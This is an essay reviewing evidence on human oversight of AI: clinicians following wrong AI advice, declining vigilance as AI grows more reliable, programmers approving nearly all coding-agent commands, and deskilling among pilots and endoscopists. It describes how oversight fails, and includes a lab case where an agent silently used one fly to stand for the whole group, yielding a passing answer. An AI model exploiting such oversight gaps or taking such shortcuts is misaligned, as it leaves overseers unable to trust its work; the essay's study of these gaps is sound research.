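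When a person and an AI make the same mistake, their agreement can look like confirmation. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by AI.

### When the AI gradually fails

An overseer may also need to notice when an AI that used to work well stops working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 participants in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe the participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Of the rest, 11 were experienced physicians and 19 were residents still working under supervision.

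Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, but edited its recommendations so that they got worse over the course of the experiment. The AI was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In the last ten cases, the researchers paired each sound with a visual trace from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

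Half of the participants, the AI-first group, saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others, the view-first group, had to give their own answer and could revise it after seeing the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes the overseer think first. It also let the researchers measure how well the view-first group did unaided.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the AI's errors there. In the first block they did worse than the AI, which was 90% accurate, so they wrongly overrode at least a tenth of its right outputs. In the later blocks they did better than the failing AI but worse than the view-first group's own first answers, which did not become significantly less accurate as the AI declined. Participants would therefore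 have done better in those blocks without the AI.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 reported a decline. On a five-point scale, average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03.

The researchers had expected cognitive forcing to help, but in the last block the view-first group got 52% of cases right and the AI-first group 65%. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, that gap could be chance, so it is weak evidence that forming a view first does harm. More strikingly, the view-first group's final answers were less accurate than its first answers. Some people must have written down the right answer, then changed it after seeing the AI's wrong one.

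Their confidence ratings suggest a possible reason. The view-first group became less confident in its first answers as the AI got worse, even though those answers were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants, having heard that the AI was 96% accurate, took disagreement with it as a sign that they were wrong. Repeating the trial with a much lower stated accuracy would help test this.

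The trial was artificial in that a real AI would rarely go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and a doctor would normally be able to examine the patient. It is also unclear how much of the final drop came from the wrong recommendations and how much from the mismatched traces. The mismatch probably didn't make the cases much harder in themselves, though, because the view-first group saw the same traces when giving its first answers.

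### Experience and wrong advice on mammograms

More experienced radiologists seem to resist wrong advice better. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

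The first two columns of figures below are the study's results. The last column uses the formula for overseen accuracy to estimate how each group would do if 70% of suggestions were right, as in the set of 40.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Estimated overseen accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
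| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Only the very experienced radiologists would do better than accepting every suggestion, and only by one percentage point. They caught more than twice as many errors as the inexperienced group but changed nearly as many correct suggestions. They too would do worse than accepting every suggestion if the product were right more than about 72% of the time. The scale has several categories, so some of the mistakes may have been small, and radiologists might treat a product they had used for years differently from one that was new to them.

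Good results from a breast-screening programme may not show that its radiologists catch the AI's errors. To tell, researchers also need to know how many cancers the AI would have found, and how many false alarms it would have raised, if it had read the same mammograms alone.

### Explanations can persuade people of wrong answers

One hope for oversight is that people will notice an AI's bad reasoning if it explains its output. A team led by Xuhai "Orson" Xu of Columbia University tested this on the diagnosis of skin conditions and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people took part, from laypeople to primary care physicians, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI.

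Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes how laypeople judged whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians had the harder task of listing the conditions that might explain a skin problem. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence level. Others also saw similar images, a heat map of the regions that most influenced the prediction, or a written explanation from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

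The written explanations made laypeople follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a written explanation raised laypeople's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the prediction alone did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1%, compared with 14.6% for the prediction alone. If these are percentage points, an AI with written explanations would have to be right about 61% of the time before it helped laypeople overall. The AI in the study was accurate enough to help them on average, but they often became more confident in wrong answers, and Zewe reports that they found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

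Physicians were much harder to mislead, and their accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. Zewe reports that they did best with a prediction alone. According to DHInsights, they improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and 17.7% with a written explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

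Comparing laypeople with physicians is difficult because they did different tasks. The study's medical students are a fairer comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. Columbia DBMI reports that the students were noticeably more likely than experienced physicians to follow wrong advice, which suggests that clinical experience offers some protection.

Explanations can also help experts. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when it also gave explanations. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to correctly identifying melanomas and harmless moles. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments from many fields and found that explanations made no significant difference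 to how well people and AI did together. Explanations are probably most useful to people who know enough to tell when they are wrong, though these people also need them less.

### Why people follow wrong advice, or reject good advice

Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, explains some of these results. In the skin study, people who saw the AI's answer before forming their own were more likely to defer to it. The effect held even for physicians, and was particularly strong for them when the AI's answer came with a written explanation.

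Anchoring explains the heart-sound trial less well. The view-first group had its own answers to anchor on but still gave many of them up. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, and these people may have had little faith in their first answers. But Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience on their results, though with only 48 people they could easily have missed one. Recording a view first may protect people only if they have good reason to trust that view.

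Divided attention is another likely cause. In an influential 2010 account, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate attention. People with several tasks tend to shift their attention from whatever a machine seems to be handling well to the other tasks. This is often sensible, since attention is limited and most of the machine's outputs are right, but it makes people more likely to miss the errors.

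This account fits the heart-sound trial less well than it fits a programmer who approves a coding agent's commands while trying to finish a project. Participants in the trial had one task, no distractions and as many replays as they wanted, yet they still followed many wrong recommendations. Tired, busy hospital staff might do worse.

People also reject good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound scans, half of which showed a severe narrowing of the aortic valve. The AI gave a high probability to every severe case. Without it, the cardiologists misdiagnosed severe cases 20.6% of the time, and with it they did only slightly better. Most of their mistakes involved a form of the disease in which the pressure difference across the valve is lower than usual, and they kept making these mistakes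 even when the AI pointed to the right diagnosis.

The AI still helped the cardiologists work faster, agree with one another more and make better referrals for further tests. Training them simply to be more suspicious of AI would probably have made their diagnoses worse.

### When checking works better

Checking tends to work better when the overseer has knowledge that the AI lacks. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, the clinical history, which the AI did not have, made radiologists more accurate. Similarly, in the skin study, people did much better than the AI when an image contained unrelated features or the patient had atypical symptoms. The AI did better when the signs of disease were subtle.

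However, people who have separate information won't necessarily use it to correct the AI. Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether the AI's advice became more useful when radiologists had the clinical history, and found no sign that it did. The history improved their diagnoses by about as much whether or not they could see the AI's output. A hospital might therefore improve diagnoses more by giving radiologists more patient notes than by giving them another instruction to check the AI carefully.

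Overseers may also need to find out soon afterwards whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In only ten were any participants told the right answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of 30 cases without practice or feedback, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was likely to be wrong.

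When participants received feedback, people working with AI tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone, by 0.12 standard deviations. Without feedback, they tended to do worse, by 0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI explained its outputs. People with AI then did better by 0.30 if they received feedback, though this estimate was uncertain, and clearly worse, by 0.31, if they did not. This could be part of the reason explanations have such mixed effects, since people who never learn the right answer can judge an explanation only by how convincing it sounds.

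Berger and colleagues note that this is a correlation. None of the experiments randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The researchers reran the analysis with each of the other factors Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the results pointed in the same direction each time. In three studies with detailed enough data, they could follow individual participants. People learned to side with the AI when it was better than they were, but only if the task gave them useful clues about the AI's performance.

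If feedback does make the difference, the laboratory results may understate how well overseers catch the AI's errors in jobs where people quickly discover their mistakes. A programmer often finds out within minutes that code doesn't run, whereas a radiologist may never learn that they misread a chest X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues had to rely on a panel of specialists for the correct answers because most of the conditions they studied have no definitive test.

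## Why does oversight get harder as the AI gets more reliable?

In several of these experiments, the AI was wrong about a quarter of the time or more. Overseeing an AI that errs once in a thousand cases is harder. People are more likely to miss errors when they are rare, and they have less incentive to check carefully when checking seldom finds anything. If the AI is an agent, people also tend to give it longer tasks as it improves, which leaves more to check.

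A more reliable AI can still give better results overall. Suppose an AI improves from 90% to 99% accuracy, and its overseer, who used to fix 40% of its errors without adding new ones, stops checking. The share of correct decisions still rises from 94% to 99%. But nobody catches the remaining errors, some of which may be very harmful.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

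Part of this effect may come from overseers reasonably raising their threshold for objecting. The overseer from the earlier table has a sensitivity of about 1.4. If a missed error is again ten times as bad as a mistaken objection, and the AI is right 90% of the time, this person does best by objecting often enough to catch 78% of its errors. If the AI is right 99% of the time, they do best with a much stricter threshold that catches only about 17%, because objecting more often would spoil too many correct outputs.

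Rare errors also give overseers little practice. Someone who checks 50 outputs a day from an AI that errs once in a thousand will encounter about one error a month. If they catch 40% of these errors, they will go two or three months between catches, so they will be slow to learn what the AI's mistakes look like.

### What it costs to have a reliable AI checked

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, studied the cost of motivating overseers in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). Yin, Su and Li restate and extend Bastani and Cachon's argument in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

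In the model, the owner of a business supplies the AI and announces how it will pay for the work. The worker then decides how much effort, e, to put into checking. The owner cannot see that effort, only whether the finished output is right. If the owner pays R for each right output, the worker expects to gain:

R × [p + (1 − p)h(e)] − c(e)

As before, p is the AI's accuracy. The catch rate h(e) rises with effort, and c(e) is the worker's cost of effort. The part in square brackets is the overseen accuracy, assuming the worker never changes a correct output to a wrong one. A worker who checks nothing still earns R × p on average, so checking adds only R × (1 − p)h(e), which shrinks as the AI improves.

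Suppose an AI's output is right with probability p, and the owner pays a worker R dollars for each right output. A careful check finds every error but takes effort the worker values at $1. The worker will check only if R × (1 − p) is at least $1, so the owner must pay at least 1/(1 − p) dollars per right output. Each error that gets through costs the owner $5,000.

| AI accuracy | Pay per output needed to get it checked | Average loss per output if nobody checks | Owner's cheaper choice |
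|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $10 | $500 | Pay for checking |
| 99% | $100 | $50 | Leave unchecked |
| 99.9% | $1,000 | $5 | Leave unchecked |

With the 99% accurate AI, checking an output takes a dollar's worth of effort and saves the owner $50 on average. The worker would check for $2 if the owner could see them do it. But the owner sees only the result, which is the same 99 times out of 100 whether or not the worker checks. To make checking worthwhile for the worker, the owner would have to pay $100 for every right output, so it is cheaper to accept the errors.

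The owner in this example is also better off with the 90% accurate AI, which costs $10 per output, than with the 99% accurate one, which costs $50. A better AI is cheaper only if it is more than 99.8% accurate. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Bastani and Cachon's research predicts that rational owners may limit or delay their use of advanced AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

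Yin and colleagues prove that no pay scheme based only on accuracy avoids this problem. Even with random spot checks, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's errors approach zero, though it may grow more slowly than in the table. They propose paying workers to catch planted errors. If the owner plants an error in 1% of outputs and pays $100 for each one found, checking earns the worker $1 per output on average, however accurate the AI is. The owner also pays about $1 per output, where the 99.9% accurate AI would otherwise have required $1,000. Workers could still game such a bonus, and Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on real data but with simulated workers, so we don't yet know how people would respond.

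The model also rules out fines. An owner who could fine workers $1,000 for each missed error would not need large bonuses, but few people would accept a job on those terms. The threat of dismissal may work like a smaller fine.

Many overseers also care about their work, and a radiologist who dreads missing a cancer may look carefully without a bonus. But this motivation can also weaken as the AI gets more reliable. If an overseer would give up $200 to avoid letting an error through, the $1 check is worth doing when the AI is 99% accurate, because it spares them $2 worth of regret on average. At 99.9%, it spares them only 20 cents' worth, which is less than the check costs.

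Checking costs less if people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose all the errors of the 99% accurate AI fall in a recognisable tenth of cases. The AI is only 90% accurate in those cases, so the owner can pay $10 to have each of them checked and leave the rest unchecked, at an average cost of about $1 per output. People already seem to adjust their effort in this way. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people tried less hard when the AI was confident, and that the best policy was to automate those cases and leave the uncertain ones to people. Making checks easier also lowers the cost, since halving the effort of a check in this example halves the pay it requires.

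### Recruiters with a better AI tried less hard

There is experimental evidence that people make less effort with a better AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each. Some received recommendations from an AI that was right 75% of the time, and others from a more accurate one. According to Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, the recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. Recruiters with the worse AI were more alert and critical, and got better at working with it. They also judged the applications more accurately than those with the better AI.

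The experiment shows that people may cut their effort by more than a better AI justifies. However, the recruiters were using advice in their own work rather than supervising a system, and the experiment did not test whether higher pay would have kept them alert.

Qi and Wang (2026) offer a possible explanation in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. In their mathematical model, a worker divides limited effort between projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always raises the total achieved, because the worker spends less effort on each project and completes more of them. If the worker overrates the AI, they put too little effort into each project, and a better AI can lower the total. Underrating the AI is less harmful, because a better AI still improves results, only more slowly. Dell'Acqua's recruiters may have overrated the better AI, but they also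 saved time, a benefit not included in their accuracy on a fixed set of résumés.

### More material than anyone can read

An AI agent leaves a long record of actions as well as a result, and the record grows with the task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds without interruption, but the longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. On Anthropic's service for software developers, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex.

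*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes three ways of overseeing AI agents: auditing their work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering them before they start. The study draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents could do its research tasks.

Auditing an AI's work can take far longer than reading its answer. Passi and Singh discuss a system of five cooperating agents that was asked which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages with a total of 7,230 words to produce the names of two cities. Reading those messages would take about half an hour.

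Checking only the answer is quicker but can miss a faulty method. The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and the scientists at first thought the agent had succeeded. They discovered the shortcut only by going through the agent's steps.

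Real-time monitoring adds time pressure, because the overseer must understand what the agent is doing before it does something harmful. Passi and Singh recommend showing overseers a few informative signs rather than everything. For example, the laboratory's lead researcher looked at a graph of a walking fly's left and right legs, which should move alternately; if they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Even a good sign can fail to reveal an error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that overlooked the difference could attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looked plausible.

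Users can steer an agent by limiting what it may do or telling it how to do the task, which reduces the need to watch it. But they then have to foresee what could go wrong. The laboratory's scientists debated how much of their method to put in the instructions. If they included too little, the agent might choose a bad method, but if they included too much, they would be doing a good part of the work themselves.

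These scientists were testing agents, so they probably checked more carefully than most users would. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced programmers often assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts can save hours, but they would not have exposed the problem with the fruit flies.

### How programmers supervise coding agents

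Programmers approve nearly everything that coding agents ask to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August figure was 97%. Anthropic warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Many users bypass some or all permission prompts. Anthropic reported in August that, by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

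Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one, but they interrupt more. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people with about 750 sessions automatically approved every action in over 40% of sessions, about twice the rate for new users. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting 5% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) to around 9%. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

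That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of careful monitoring. Only 32% of them were to supply missing technical context or a correction, while 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone who has turned off the prompts can also object only by interrupting. And people who reach 750 sessions probably found the agent reliable from the start, so the figures may not show how any one person changes.

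### Fatigue or sensible trust?

These approval rates may mean that users are worn out by prompts and click without reading, or that they have learned the agent is usually right and decided to focus elsewhere. Anthropic has suggested both explanations, the first when arguing for its automated check and the second in its study of autonomy.

The approval rate alone is not enough to judge whether users review commands carefully. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who refused every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.9%, almost the same as the 100% approved by someone who never read anything. Users who approve 97% refuse 30 commands in every 1,000, so they must refuse at least 29 for reasons other than danger, such as disliking the agent's approach.

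Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command is more informative but also inconclusive. Testers refused the command less often as sessions went on, which could reflect fatigue or trust, since a tester who has seen 50 harmless commands has some reason to expect another. Fatigue from the session cannot explain why about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early on. They may have already trusted the agent, brought a habit of clicking through approvals from their own work, or not cared much about a test environment.

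Sensible trust should also be selective. A programmer who lets the agent run tests without asking but reads any command that deletes files is using their attention well. The very broad permission rules that many users write look more like impatience, unless they are working on a disposable copy where nothing valuable can be lost. Users do reject the agent's plans far more often than its commands, which suggests that they concentrate on some decisions. But they may reject a plan just because they wanted something different, so these rejections are weak evidence of whether they would notice danger.

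An experiment could help separate fatigue from trust as explanations. Researchers could plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands in programmers' real projects, with their general consent, and randomly give some of the programmers a break beforehand. The break should help them catch more of the planted commands if the cause is fatigue, but make little difference if the cause is trust built up over months. Varying how dangerous the commands look would show whether people read more carefully when more is at stake. As in any test with planted errors, the researchers would also need to count how often programmers refuse ordinary safe commands.

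In Qi and Wang's model, making less effort is a problem mainly when people overrate the AI. Researchers could test whether users overrate the agent by asking how often they think it proposes something harmful and comparing their answers with an audit of a random sample of its actions. Anthropic has examined sessions that its safety system flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But flagged sessions are much more likely than others to contain harm, so a programmer can't use either figure to judge how risky an ordinary session is.

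A further test would be to give some users a less reliable agent in a setting where its mistakes could do no damage. If their trust is sensible, they should check more after seeing a few errors. The heart-sound trial gives some reason to doubt that they would, because participants' average trust barely fell even as the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong.

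## Do people who oversee AI lose skill, or fail to gain it?

An overseer who pays full attention may still miss an error because they no longer know the work well enough to recognise one. People lose some skills when a machine takes over the tasks they used to practise, and learners who let an AI do their work learn less from it. The evidence is much less clear on how quickly experienced people lose skill, whether the loss lasts, and whether supervising an AI causes it. Most of the evidence comes from people who used automation or AI in their own work.

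### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that automation erodes skill. It mainly discusses industrial plants where designers automated whatever they could and left a human operator to monitor the computer running the process and take over when the computer failed.

Taking over from a computer requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. An expert who has spent years watching a computer run the process may have become a novice again. If the readings look wrong after they take over, they won't know whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged their last adjustment. Their knowledge of the plant also fades when they don't use it. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this knowledge,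 because operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens.

The computer also tends to hand over control when something unusual has gone wrong. The operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but is out of practice and suddenly has a great deal to do. A more reliable computer makes this worse because it gives the operator fewer chances to practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

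Skilled operators can still perform badly when they take over from automation. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Even a highly skilled operator lacks that information when they have to take over suddenly, though they could regain it fairly quickly. A test that switches off the automation without warning can therefore underestimate an operator's skill.

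Bainbridge also raised the concern that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on skills they had learned as manual operators, which later operators would never acquire. If so, a plant could run safely for years and become dangerous only when those first operators retired.

### What pilots forget

Bainbridge's paper contains few measurements, but researchers have since tested airline pilots, whose job now consists largely of supervising machines that fly the plane. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours each on average. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer, switched off.

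The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. As they approached the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude 10% of the time when flying by hand and 2% of the time with the autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They had the most trouble holding their speed while breaking off a landing, and missed the target speed in 12 of 32 attempts under one of the two manual set-ups.

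The pilots did worse on tasks that required more thought. All 16 had learned to navigate with radio beacons, but none had kept up the skill. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by nearly 4,700 feet on average. The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for instrument failures and then made instruments fail. The pilots had trouble recognising the failures.

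Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that found a similar pattern. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported on pilots whom they had trained and then kept from flying for four months. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures. This is worrying for oversight because noticing that a system has gone wrong depends more on thinking than on handling the controls.

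Hand-flying skill can fade as well. Haslbeck and Hörmann tested 126 randomly chosen airline pilots for *Flying the Needles* (2016) and found that recent practice was a better predictor of how precisely they flew by hand than total experience was. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, so precision may decline before those errors appear. Neither study tested its pilots before they began using automation, so neither measured how much skill they lost.

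### An accounting firm that lost its know-how

Office skills can fade in a similar way. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studied an accounting firm that had used software for years to manage fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. This work includes calculating depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost over the years it is used. When the firm stopped using the software, it found that its accountants could no longer do the work properly themselves.

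The researchers describe a vicious circle. The software worked well, so the accountants relied on it and paid less attention to what it was doing, to their own competence and to whether its output was right. As they understood the work less, they depended on the software more. Managers became complacent too, because while the accounts were correct they had little reason to check whether anybody could still produce them by hand.

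The case covered a single firm, and the researchers reconstructed the decline afterwards instead of measuring it with repeated tests. The software also followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. But the accountants, like many overseers of AI, remained responsible for what a machine produced. The case also lasted years, whereas most experiments on AI and skill last hours or months.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

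The most widely discussed evidence that AI makes people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average. In late 2021 the centres began using AI on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before this change with examinations done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell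 from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

However, AI was not the only change. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. Detection may have fallen because the new patients had fewer adenomas or because the doctors hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it, but the fall was about as large after adjusting for age and sex.

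The results on AI days are also puzzling. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, although that difference could be chance. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. A change in patients or workload could have lowered detection both with and without AI, as could a real loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

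The fall was also very uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose drop is small enough to be chance. The women did about a quarter of the examinations in the first period but account for roughly two thirds of the overall fall. The two centres that started with the highest rates fell the most, as you'd expect if they had been lucky in the first period. Luck can't be the whole explanation, though, because detection fell at all four centres.

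Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably had not forgotten how to find adenomas. They still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so they had not lost practice in the way Bainbridge feared. They seem more likely to have got used to waiting for the AI to mark something. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI. Such a habit should be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

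The doctors may instead have been concentrating on other parts of the job. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in a letter about the study. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths might spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel lining or judging which growths are dangerous. The number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, did stay almost the same, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. But the study was too small to rule out a change of up to about half in either direction. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

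### The Norwegian colonoscopy study

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested whether doctors are worse at colonoscopy after they stop using AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian team followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each before the study.

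The table compares those six with the Polish doctors. An odds ratio of 1 means the odds of finding a growth did not change, and a ratio below 1 means they fell.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| When doctors worked without AI | On AI-free days, while using AI on other days | After the AI had gone |
| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
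| Before AI | 28.4% of 795 | 28.3% of 1,075 |
| After AI arrived (Poland) or left (Norway) | 22.4% of 648 | 27.2% of 1,045 |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss, but they may still have lost some skill. The confidence interval allows for anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. A fall of six points, as in Poland, looks unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a fall of three or four. The two studies' results may differ only by chance. If their measures were comparable, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between their odds ratios about 7% of the time.

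The difference in timing may also explain the results. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI might weaken doctors' unaided performance while they still use it on other days, and that doctors recover once the AI is removed. Their study can't confirm this, because it did not test the doctors without AI during the second phase. Some doctors might also have done badly for their first week or two without AI and then recovered, and an average over a hundred or more examinations could hide that.

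The outcome measures also differ, which could matter. A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, and only some polyps are adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm. The Norwegian doctors judged the size of each polyp by eye, and polyps under 5 mm did not count. Yet AI is particularly useful for finding small growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Repici and colleagues in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma of 5 mm or less from 26.5% to 33.7%. If doctors lost the habit of looking for tiny adenomas, the Norwegian measure would largely fail to detect the change.

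The experienced Norwegian doctors also did no better while they had the AI. They found a polyp of 5 mm or more in 26.7% of examinations with it, slightly less often than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have disliked the tool and not used it well. People who never came to rely on an AI are unlikely to get much worse when it is removed, so these doctors' results are weak evidence about people who do rely on one.

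The Norwegian study is better evidence about lasting loss, because it was planned in advance and had more examinations per doctor. The Polish study is better evidence about doctors who switch between working with and without AI, which is how many of them will probably work. But too much else changed during that study for it to show that the AI caused the fall. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, and doctors who already had high detection rates improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls it a "reassuring signal". But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some harm from the AI.

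### When learners use AI

Unlike experienced doctors, trainees may never have to learn to find growths without AI. The other seven doctors in Norway had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. AI raised the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of 5 mm or more from 31.9% to 39.5%. When they no longer had AI, the share was 36.3%, so they seem to have kept some of the benefit.

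That impression is misleading, because the doctors who did most of the examinations in the last phase were mainly those who had found more polyps from the start. If every doctor had gone back to their original rate, the figure would still have been 35.8%. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase, so the study could easily have missed a modest gain or loss. The last phase came an average of about 17 months after the first. Doctors at this stage would normally be expected to improve in that time, so the AI might have held them back without making them worse than when they started.

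A Polish study of trainees is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. All six did at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, and the researchers examined the first 1,000 that each did afterwards without AI. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The AI-trained group also spent longer looking, about nine minutes compared with eight, though times were missing for 38% of examinations.

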